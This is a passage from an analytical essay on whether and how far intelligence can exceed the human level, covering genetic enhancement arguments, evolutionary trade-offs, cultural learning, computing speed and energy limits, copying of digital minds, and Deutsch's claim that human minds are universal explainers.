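Hsu guesses that the mathematician John von Neumann was about six standard deviations above average. On these assumptions, von Neumann needed only about 424 more favourable copies than the average person, which would leave him more than 9,500 short of the full 20,000. The chance of getting all 20,000 at random is about one in 10^6,020. The luckiest of a hundred billion people would be less than seven standard deviations above average, so the absence of anyone much cleverer than von Neumann is no evidence against the calculation.

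The answer depends heavily on how common the unfavourable versions are. If there are N variants and the unfavourable version of each has frequency p, removing all the unfavourable versions raises a person by √(2Np ÷ (1 − p)) standard deviations.

| Frequency of each unfavourable version | Gain with 10,000 variants |
|---|---|
| 50% | 141 standard deviations |
| 20% | 71 |
| 10% | 47 |
| 1% | 14 |

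Hsu thinks the unfavourable versions are mostly the rarer ones, with typical frequencies of 10% to 20%. His estimate of about 100 standard deviations ignores frequency for simplicity. The number of variants is also uncertain, because he estimated it from a few thousand people and the signal was smaller than the noise. But even the figure in the bottom row of the table is far above von Neumann's level.

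Breeders have achieved changes on this scale. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content in maize, the high and low strains differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay roughly one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day, a rate that probably no wild chicken ever reached.

However, the addition is not reliable as far out as 141 standard deviations. Hsu estimated that about as many variants affect height as affect intelligence. The standard deviation of men's height is about 7 centimetres, so the same sum gives a man nearly 12 metres tall. His bones would break, because weight grows with the cube of height while bone strength grows only with the square. The variants' effects may add up across the normal range of height, but they must stop doing so long before 12 metres.

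Hsu explains that the effects of gene variants add up neatly within the normal range because few people carry the combinations in which variants might interact, such as two unfavourable variants that each have a frequency of 10%. Interactions between genes can therefore be common and still account for little of the difference between people. He describes biology as linear combinations of "nonlinear gadgets", with most people having the same gadgets in slightly different proportions. But someone with every favourable variant would have a combination that has never existed, and data on ordinary people provide almost no evidence of how it would work. Favourable variants may also cause harm elsewhere in the body. For example, hens that lay an egg a day often have brittle bones because the shells use up so much calcium.

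Hsu's argument is still good evidence that people somewhat cleverer than anyone in history are biologically possible, since a few more standard deviations would require only a few hundred more favourable copies. He believes some possible people would be as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond the average. That is a much smaller extrapolation than 141 standard deviations, and the results of selectively breeding maize and chickens make it believable.

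### Why people are not cleverer already

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig are much less optimistic about enhancement. They argue that mental traits are already compromises, so having more of a useful trait is often worse. Concentration is one example. Suppose that the reward from a task after t seconds is 1 − e^(−0.6t), which rises quickly at first and then levels off, and that switching to another task takes 5 seconds. Switching after about 2.9 seconds is best, and earns 0.104 units of reward per second. Someone who concentrates for 10 seconds each time earns only 0.067, over a third less.

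Drug trials show a similar pattern. In one, the wakefulness drug modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped people who did poorly on a word-association task but impaired those who did well. Improving one ability can also harm another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed limitless but who had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression. Hills and Hertwig conclude that a generally enhanced "supermind" is possible but extremely unlikely.

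Their examples show that it is hard to improve a brain by turning up one setting, but not that the whole system is as good as possible. Hills and Hertwig explicitly deny that the mind is optimally designed. In the example of concentration, a mind that got the same reward from each task in half the time would do better at every setting, although the best moment to switch tasks would change.

Bostrom and Sandberg turned the same worry into a test, first in *The Wisdom of Nature* and then in the 2021 chapter with van der Merwe. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should be able to answer the question "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They accept three kinds of answer. Circumstances may have changed, as they have with food. Evolution may have been unable to produce the trait, or too slow. Or people may want something that doesn't increase the number of their descendants, such as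 contraception. They advise caution if there is no such answer. Drugs that reduce the need for sleep are suspect, for instance, because sleep has functions that nobody fully understands.

A machine passes this test more easily than a drug does. It can use as much electricity as a town, it is made of materials that no animal could grow, and people would value one that proved theorems even if it left no descendants. The point about materials is harder to use, though, because Bostrom and colleagues add the condition that evolution must also have been unable to get the same benefit by other means. If neurons could have done the same job as silicon chips, it is not enough that animals can't make chips.

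The test also shows which of Hills and Hertwig's compromises could limit machines. Some come from the body, such as competition for calories. Others come from the problem itself, because any mind with limited time has to decide when to give up on an approach, and will sometimes give up too soon or too late. Machines face that compromise too, though a faster or better-informed machine can still perform better.

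### Brains or culture

Some anthropologists doubt that individual intelligence explains much of human success. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich argues that people do well because they inherit knowledge that nobody could have worked out alone. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people lived comfortably. They ate nardoo, a plant that the Aboriginal people also ate, but did not prepare it the same way, and it made them weaker.

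An experiment with children and apes supports this view. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, and far better at learning from others. Adults would have beaten the chimpanzees at everything, but adults have had many years to learn from their culture.

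This weakens one argument for superintelligence. If a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's led directly to spacecraft, another modest improvement might have an equally large effect. But if most of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, a somewhat better brain might add much less. Culture would also explain why people with modern brains took so long to start farming.

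The influence of culture on genetic effects also undermines Hsu's calculation. *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* (Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, 2021) argues that measured genetic effects depend on the culture of a particular society at a particular time, and that culture can hide, reveal or even reverse them. A variant that is favourable in a country with universal schooling may do nothing elsewhere, so there may be no single list of favourable variants to collect.

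But the cultural explanation does not imply that human brains are the best possible. If copying other people usually worked better than solving problems alone, selection would have favoured good learners over good inventors. Individual people may therefore be rather poor at original thought compared with what is possible. A system better than humans at both absorbing culture and adding to it would have an advantage in everything culture makes possible.

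### From the mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) contains a well-known picture of how small the human range of intelligence is. A line starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, reaches the village idiot and Einstein a little further on, and then continues far to the right. The village idiot and Einstein seem in everyday life to mark the two ends of the scale, but all people have nearly the same brain, so the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny next to the difference between a mouse and a human.

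Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, found this convincing until he read the work of Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress. If the human range were tiny, machines should cross it almost at once. But chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

Grace suggests that harmful mutations could explain why people differ so much in intelligence. Every generation acquires new ones, and selection removes them only gradually. It is easy to make a machine worse by breaking a random part, but that doesn't mean it is easy to build a better one. Large differences between people would then be weak evidence about how hard it is to surpass the most intelligent of them. If most unfavourable variants are damage, Hsu's ideal person, who has none of them, would be an undamaged version of the present human design, and a better design might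 be completely different.

Alexander accepts that mutations may explain human variation, but still finds it strange that the human range is so wide compared with the gap between mice and people. He considers whether Yudkowsky's picture is wrong. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, perhaps the village idiot scores 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. Einstein would then be further from the average person than the average person is from a mouse.

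Actual brain measurements don't settle the matter. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). In absolute size, the largest brain among the 46 men exceeded the smallest by 450 cubic centimetres, and the smallest exceeded the largest chimpanzee brain by 550. Alexander rightly calls absolute brain size a very weak guide to intelligence, because little of the variation in intelligence between people is associated with it.

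If Alexander's alternative is right, steady progress in AI would take a long time to cross the human range. But he notes that it also makes minds far beyond ours more plausible. Evolution would have raised intelligence enormously in a few million years without a radically new kind of brain, so perhaps general intelligence is easy to scale up once it exists. He compares general intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but can be made bigger by adding more hydrogen. He admits that chess programs and self-driving cars had not improved in that way.

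Neither version of the scale is evidence of how far intelligence can exceed Einstein's. Yudkowsky's version makes the human range look small, so Einstein no longer seems bound to be near the top. But Yudkowsky draws a long empty stretch beyond Einstein because he already believes that much greater intelligence is possible.

### How much room there is

Evolution selects for reproduction, through small changes and under tight limits on energy, and its products vary greatly in how close they come to what physics allows. Rod cells in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest amount of light that can be detected. Crops are far from the physical limit, typically turning about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them into plant matter, while an ordinary solar panel turns more than 20% into electricity.

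Human intelligence could be like either. The four premises make it unlikely that humans are exactly at the maximum, and Hsu's argument suggests that even human biology could support higher intelligence. The evidence from evolution therefore supports the view that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it doesn't show by how much.

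## How computers and brains differ in speed, size, energy and copying

Evolution probably did not produce the highest possible intelligence, but people still need a way to build a machine that exceeds the human level. Chalmers argues that whatever method produces human-level AI will probably be extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems.

1. If people create human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
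2. If they do it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will give them an AI more intelligent than any human.
4. So if people create human-level AI, they will soon create something above the human level, unless a disaster or a decision stops them.

Chalmers thinks the second and third premises follow from the definition of "extendible", so only the first needs defending. Some methods aren't extendible. Getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent, and emulating a brain more accurately does not make the emulation more intelligent. But programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers who got human-level AI from machine learning could improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

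The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that nobody can extend a method forever. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to pass the human level. He is right, but a small extension would support only a small lead. The third premise also has a gap. Chalmers defines human-level AI by the average person and the next level by the most intelligent person, and a method could run out of improvements between the two. How far AI can go therefore depends largely on how much room there is for improvement. Digital machinery allows several improvements that need no new theory of intelligence.

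### Six advantages of digital machinery

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers get more powerful. The simplest is faster input and output. Current language models can take in several books in seconds, whereas someone who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours for a 90,000-word novel. But this speed may have a drawback. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might never need such abstractions. Training on human data seems to give models some of them anyway, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether this is enough.

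Engineers can increase processing speed by making each step faster or by carrying out more steps at once. Faster steps reduce the time any chain of reasoning takes, while simultaneous steps help only if the work can be split up, as when a program tries many possible proofs. A wide enough search might find answers that no person would think of, which begins to look like quality superintelligence. But unguided search fails at nearly every realistic problem, including chess, because there are too many possibilities. Chess programs became strong by getting better at choosing which moves to examine, so extra speed improves the quality of thinking only if the system is also good at choosing where to look.

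Larger memory is the strongest candidate for producing quality superintelligence. People can hold only a handful of items in mind at once. A machine that held a thousand-page proof in memory could notice that page 900 contradicts page 12, which a person rereading one page at a time might never notice. But the machine must also be able to use what it holds, and Genewein and colleagues list very long inputs among the things current models still handle badly.

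A program can also move from one computer to another, whereas a person is tied to one brain. Being able to move doesn't by itself make a mind faster or better, but it lets the same mind benefit from every later improvement in hardware.

Exact copying leads to collective superintelligence. Every new surgeon needs many years of training, but copying a trained model takes about as long as copying any other large file. The copy has everything the original learned. Operators can also pause a copy, store it and restart it when they need it.

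Copies of a network can share what they learn after being copied. Each copy calculates how its adjustable numbers should change in response to its own experience, and a program averages these changes and applies the average to every copy. If a thousand copies practise on different cases for a day, each can benefit from a thousand days of practice, so sharing improves the individual copies as well as the group. This advantage has limits, because records of other people's decisions can be misleading. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked very ill, and did not record how ill they looked, a machine that learned from the records might conclude that the drug kills people.

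### Clock speed and thinking speed

In *Brain Efficiency*, the engineer Jacob Cannell compares the brain with the graphics chips that run most AI models. The table combines his figures with a standard count of neurons.

| | Human brain | Graphics chip of about 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest steps per second | About 1,000 | About 1 billion |
| Fastest signals | About 100 metres per second | About half the speed of light |
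| Basic parts | 86 billion neurons, hundreds of trillions of synapses | Tens of billions of transistors |
| Power | 10 to 20 watts | About 300 watts |

Yudkowsky uses a lower figure for the brain, about 100 sequential steps per second, which makes the chip's clock ten million times faster. In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Yudkowsky takes it as obvious that a skilled enough builder could use the long chains of steps a chip can run to get general intelligence from fewer operations than the brain needs.

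A processor whose clock ticks a billion times a second is ten million times faster than a neuron, but this does not mean that a computer would think ten million times faster than a person. A simple processor carries out one operation, such as a multiplication, per tick, while a vast number of the brain's synapses can act at once. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. A processor that did one of these per tick would need 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁹ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to get through one second of brain activity, so it would think 100,000 times slower than a person.

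Graphics chips avoid this problem by carrying out a huge number of operations per tick, so total operations per second are a better guide to thinking speed than clock speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many operations per second it takes to match the brain's abilities. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) is enough, given the right software. A floating-point operation is a piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In his full report for Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, estimates based on the brain's mechanisms range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

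Dividing a machine's total computing speed by the speed needed to match the brain gives a rough upper limit on how much faster than a person it could run the same kind of mind. A thousand chips that each run at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s have a total of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If matching the brain's abilities takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the limit is 1,000 times. It is 100,000 times at the low end of Carlsmith's range (10¹³ FLOP/s) and 10 times at the high end (10¹⁷ FLOP/s).

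These figures assume that the work divides evenly and that signals between the chips arrive on time. In a brain-sized machine, signals would arrive too late for a mind ten million times faster than ours. The brain's fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so the machine's signals would have to travel at 1 billion metres per second, more than three times the speed of light. The machine would therefore have to be less than a third as wide as a brain, which would make it very hard to cool. A thousandfold speed-up is much easier, because signals at the speed of light could cross a machine hundreds of metres wide in time.

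A thousandfold speed-up would still be an enormous advantage. A mind at that speed could put the equivalent of a 40-year career into one problem in about two weeks. However, the rest of the world would not speed up. A one-hour experiment would feel like six weeks to such a mind, and a 12-week drug trial would feel like 230 years.

### A faster dog

Speeding up a mind lets it do more of what it can already do, but doesn't give it new abilities. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked a mailing list whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would. The computer scientist Hal Finney, whose answer appears in Hara Ra's *Re: Genius dogs* (1997), thought that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they worked.

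If Finney is right, speeding up an AGI at the level of the median person would produce a huge amount of competent work but nothing like the theory of relativity. This is a good objection to treating speed as a substitute for quality, but it is weaker if the AGI is already as good as the best scientists.

Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. But this would be a speed-up of about 158 million times, which would require signals in a brain-sized machine to travel at about 50 times the speed of light. The project also had to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking could not make that production instantaneous.

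But at 1,000 times human speed, the same group could do five years of thinking in less than two days. No human group could compete with it on problems where progress is limited by how fast people can think. On those problems it would meet Yudkowsky and Soares's standard for superintelligence, even if none of its members ever had an idea that a person couldn't have.

### How close neurons are to their limits

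Douglas Fox argues in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* that physics leaves little room for improving brains by adding neurons or speeding up their connections. A bigger brain has longer wiring, so signals take longer to cross it. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, transmit faster if they are thicker, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Thicker axons also take up more space, so wiring fills a larger share of the brain in species with bigger brains. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows are no cleverer than mice.

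Primates partly avoid this problem because most of their neurons stay small even in species with large brains. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms.

Neurons can't shrink much further, though. Axons transmit signals through ion channels, tiny valves that heat can open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one opening by accident makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

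Heat is another obstacle to a denser brain. Cannell calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, with the same power output, would reach about 900°C without active cooling. Laughlin nevertheless doubts there is a hard limit. He expects diminishing returns instead, in an earlier version of Fox's article, Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*.

This is good evidence that evolution could not do much better with neurons, but machines don't have to use them. Fox points out that engineers, unlike evolution, can start again with a new technology. Chips face a similar trade-off between size and noise, since a single stray atom can make a transistor unreliable if its features are smaller than about 10 nanometres. But that limit is a fifteenth of the width at which axons become too noisy, and signals in a chip travel more than a million times faster.

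### The least energy a computation needs

Cannell makes a stronger claim than Fox. He argues that the brain is close to the best anyone could do with 10 watts, even with electronics. Testing this requires knowing the least energy a computation can use.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information produces heat. Before erasure, a bit may be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and afterwards it is certainly 0. Its entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. An amount of heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by Q ÷ T, and therefore:

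Q ≥ kT ln 2

Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 20 joules a second. At the minimum energy per bit, that would be enough to erase 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits a second.

If 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain, the brain has the energy for about seven million bit erasures per operation, which suggests it is nowhere near the thermodynamic limit. The physicist David Wolpert agrees in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. Jess Riedel, also a physicist, says in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) that the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. Yudkowsky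 has called the brain's computation about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, and cites this gap as a reason to expect much better machines.

Cannell thinks this is the wrong comparison, because a synapse does much more than erase a bit. He treats it as an analogue multiplier, which represents a number as an amount of electric charge. With only a few charged particles, random variation would swamp the number, so he estimates that 8-bit precision, or 256 distinguishable levels, takes about 100,000 of them. On this estimate, the brain's synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt, and sending signals along its wiring takes about another watt. The 10 watts the brain actually uses would then be within about a factor of ten of the minimum.

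The blogger DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that physics doesn't require Cannell's analogue method of multiplication. The minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for the analogue method. For 10¹⁴ multiplications a second, this lowers the minimum power from about a tenth of a watt to five millionths of a watt. Moving information doesn't have to use energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space uses none, however far it carries its data.

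Cannell answered that practical multipliers need wiring, and conceded that he should always have specified that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit as heat. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use far less energy, but they remain undeveloped. Their leading advocate, Michael Frank, estimates in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that funders have spent tens of millions on them over several decades, compared with trillions on ordinary computing.

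The two sides therefore agree that physics permits machines far more efficient than brains, which is enough for the in-principle claim, but they disagree about what engineers can build. DaemonicSigil's argument about thermodynamics is stronger than Cannell's, though Cannell's estimates give reasonable grounds to doubt that familiar kinds of chip will deliver a millionfold improvement.

Efficient synapses could also carry out an inefficient procedure. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers in your head keeps billions of neurons running for minutes, while a pocket calculator does it instantly on a tiny battery. Cannell believes the brain's methods are good too, but calls this part of his case "softer and less quantitative".

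### Machines with more than 20 watts

Even if Cannell is right and no computer ever does more thinking per watt than a brain, a computer can use as much power as its owners will pay for, while a brain is limited to about 20 watts. At the brain's efficiency, 20 megawatts would run a million minds at human speed. Hardware a thousand times less efficient would still run a thousand on the same power.

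Cannell also expects AI systems to think much faster than people by using enormous resources. He calculates that an artificial brain as efficient as ours would need about 10 kilowatts, roughly what four electric kettles use, to run 1,000 times faster, and about 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. But he disputes the prediction that an AI could become vastly more intelligent within days, before anyone had time to build it more hardware.

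Efficiency does affect what people can afford. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of experts and finish perhaps ten times sooner. If this took 50,000 minds running at ten times human speed, on hardware a thousand times less efficient than a brain, each mind would use 200 kilowatts and the group would use 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. That is expensive but not absurd, since companies are already investing in AI sites that use gigawatts. With the brain's efficiency, the same group would need only 10 megawatts.

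### When copies beat one mind

Running many minds is often easier than running one very fast one. Cannell estimated that a 2021 graphics chip could do the calculations for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory the network needed. About a thousand chips together could hold the network, and they would have enough processing power to run a thousand copies at once.

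Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast human-level AIs would amount to superintelligence, but they distinguish this from making any single model more intelligent. The benefit of extra copies depends on the work. Suppose a job takes one mind 1,000 hours, 50 of which go to steps that can't be divided, and each copy adds 0.1 hours of coordination. With n copies, the job takes 50 + 950/n + 0.1n hours.

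| Copies | Hours | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 146 | 6.8 times |
| 100 | 69.5 | 14.4 times |
| 1,000 | 151 | 6.6 times |

The fastest group here has about 100 members, and a group of 1,000 is slower than a group of 10. Even if coordination took no time, the 50 indivisible hours would limit the speedup to a factor of 20. Digital minds could spend less time on coordination, because they can exchange far more information than people can. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, which would remove many layers of management. The indivisible steps would remain, although faster hardware could shorten them.

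Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 101 advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If they are identical and all go wrong on the same questions, the vote is right only 60% of the time, no better than a single adviser, and their agreement creates false confidence.

Copies are most useful when their answers can be checked, as a computer can check a proof. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. But if every copy lacks an idea that the proof requires, the chance is zero however many attempts they make.

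It also matters which mind is copied. A reader of Cannell's second post asked whether 1,000 Einsteins or 10,000 average scientists would contribute more to science. The reader would bet on the Einsteins, with more confidence in theoretical physics than in chemistry, and Cannell broadly agreed. Unlike a human scientist, an AI model can be copied, so a company could make every member of a digital research group as able as its best model.

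The drawback of copying is a lack of variety. Cannell expects the high cost of training to lead to "many instances of a few minds". Human organisations gain a lot from members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far a group of nearly identical models can get the same benefit. At present, the specialists in such a group are often the same model with different instructions. Developers could train the copies separately until they differed substantially, but pooling what they learn would then be harder, because averaging the changes that training makes to each copy works best when the copies are alike.

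## Whether human minds are already universal

David Deutsch, the physicist who described the universal quantum computer, holds that people can create any explanation that anything could create. On this view, faster hardware, larger memory and the ability to be copied would let an AI do more of what people already do, but it could never understand something that people could never understand.

Deutsch makes this argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the main passage. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's reply has four steps.

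1. If human brains fall short, they lack either speed and memory or something else.
2. Tools can make up for a lack of speed and memory, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.
3. In every other respect brains and computers are already universal, meaning that with the right program each can carry out any computation that another can.
4. So if people still couldn't understand some part of the world, it would have no explanation at all, and believing in it would be like believing in the supernatural.

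Deutsch uses "explanation" to mean more than a correct prediction. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that any thinking machine would have to create knowledge in the same way, and he would therefore call it a person.

### Following a program and understanding it

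The third step starts from the almost undisputed fact that a patient person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any computer program, because the basic steps are simple. But it could take a very long time. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ steps a second was probably enough to match a brain. A person doing one step a second without sleeping would need 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years, to reproduce one second of work by a machine that fast. Reproducing an hour of its work would take about 114 billion years, more than eight times the age of the universe.

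Deutsch would let a computer do the steps, which saves time but makes it less clear who understands the result. The man in Searle's Chinese room follows every rule without learning any Chinese. One commenter in the online discussion says that with endless paper he could probably calculate a huge value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and still have nothing to say about the answer. Another replies, fairly, that Deutsch never equated computing with understanding. But then the fact that a person with enough time, pencil and paper can carry out any computation can't establish Deutsch's conclusion without a further premise about explanation.

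*Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), an interview with Deutsch, shows how much depends on that premise. Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, suggested that a superintelligent alien might have no more success teaching us than a person would have teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch answered that a chicken has too little memory, but he guessed that a chimpanzee's brain has enough, and that microscopic surgery could in principle give it the knowledge it needs to learn language and become creative.

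If that guess is correct, chimpanzees already have the hardware of a universal mind, and they still can't understand quantum theory. Minds with universal hardware can therefore differ enormously in what they understand. To exclude a similar gap above people, Deutsch has to assume that no kind of mental software is better than ours. His book is tentative on this point. He writes that human abilities seem to have arrived in a single jump, and that he knows of no plausible argument that they belong to separate levels.

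### When more memory means more understanding

In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that people can keep only about four unfamiliar items in mind at once. They get round this by learning to treat a familiar group of items as one. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than a beginner if the position came from a real game, but lost almost all of this advantage if the pieces were placed at random. A small working memory therefore doesn't put a fixed limit on how complicated an idea a person can grasp, which supports Deutsch's argument. But grouping works only for material that breaks up into meaningful parts.

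Suppose a theory consists of 1,000 statements, and a few of them contradict each other, but only when taken together. Someone who doesn't know where to look has to check every combination.

| Statements in the contradiction | Combinations to check | Person, one per second | Machine, a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 5.8 days | 0.0005 seconds |
| 3 | 166 million | 5.3 years | 0.17 seconds |
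| 4 | 41 billion | 1,312 years | 41 seconds |

In the bottom row, no person working alone would live to finish the search, but anyone could understand the contradiction once the machine pointed it out, because a person can hold four statements in mind at once. If the contradiction needed fifty statements and had no simpler pattern, a person could verify it line by line with notes but might never see why it held. It would then be hard to say whether the person lacked memory or understanding.

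Some proofs are far too long for anyone to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that you can colour each whole number up to 7,824 red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all share a colour. They also proved that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof fills about 200 terabytes and would take roughly 250,000 years to read at 25 characters a second.

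Mathematicians understand how the program divided the problem into cases, but they have no simple reason why the limit falls at 7,825. Deutsch could reply that there may be no such reason, in which case the computer hasn't understood anything that people have missed. A machine that had a real explanation, used it to solve related problems, and could not convey it to any person would be a better counterexample, but nobody has produced one.

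Even then, the machine might succeed with a patient enough pupil. A commenter in the online discussion recalls that at nursery-school age he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, but he needed years of growing up before he could learn what the mathematics of symmetry implies for semiconductors. An explanation that took 500 years to learn would still count as understandable to people in Deutsch's sense, but no one would live long enough to learn it.

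### Truths that may be closed to us

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the opposite view its usual name, cognitive closure, in 1989. A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. McGinn's main example is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He thinks this property is natural, but that people can't form the concept needed to understand it. Kuhn's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)* quotes McGinn's later description of the bond between mind and brain as a mystery "that human intelligence will never unravel".

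The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly separates problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, a conversation between the two linguists, Moro suggests that one mystery may be how people can say new things that nothing in their surroundings prompted.

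One argument against universality compares people with other animals. Dogs can't do arithmetic and don't notice that they can't. The human brain also evolved, so it would be odd if it had no similar gaps. Deutsch replies that the comparison fails because other animals don't create explanations at all. That difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can create every explanation.

Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism is weaker. If people can't explain something, it follows that it has no explanation only if people can explain everything that has one, which McGinn denies. Deutsch's complaint that such claims are arbitrary is stronger, since anyone can call an unsolved problem a mystery. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it. People can also at least ask how brains produce consciousness, whereas no dog wonders about prime numbers. But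 if there are thoughts that people can't have, nobody could give an example of one, so a list of everything people have understood so far can't show whether such thoughts exist.

### Is there a universal level, and are people on it?

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist John Storrs Hall defines universality as a level of ability at which a learning system can go on improving itself without limit. He treats whether such a level exists and whether humans have reached it as separate questions. The level might exist even if people fell just short of it.

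He finds several reasons to doubt that it exists. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Early programs that tried to extend their own knowledge, such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, started well but then stopped making progress. Every learner also needs a bias towards some patterns over others, and a strong bias makes learning fast but narrow.

On the other side, Hall cites Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which will find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can run it exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations. He also points to evolution, which faced the same search problem as AM and did not stop at single cells. He finds the argument from science most compelling. Individual scientists forget things, get stuck in their ways and die, but the scientific community keeps replacing its own basic assumptions,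 and he sees no upper bound on what it can learn. He concludes that universality is possible and that machines will differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

A few centuries of success are weak evidence that there is no upper bound. The argument also shifts from individuals to communities, which can have knowledge that no member could hold alone. Hall partly accepts this, and thinks the average person may be just below the universal level. Like Finney, he doubts that speeding up an ordinary mind would produce an Einstein, but he suggests that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. The 140 figure is very rough, since Hall supports it with the share of the population who become scientists or engineers.

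Deutsch rejects even this much variation. Harris asked him to imagine that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ above 100 and that the survivors' descendants never exceeded that score. Harris argued that nobody would then have invented the computer. Deutsch replied that IQ is a kind of knowledge and depends on culture, and that for most of history people had the capacity for science but lived in cultures that stifled it. Culture matters, but Deutsch gave Harris no evidence that it accounts for all the differences between people.

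### LeCun against Hassabis

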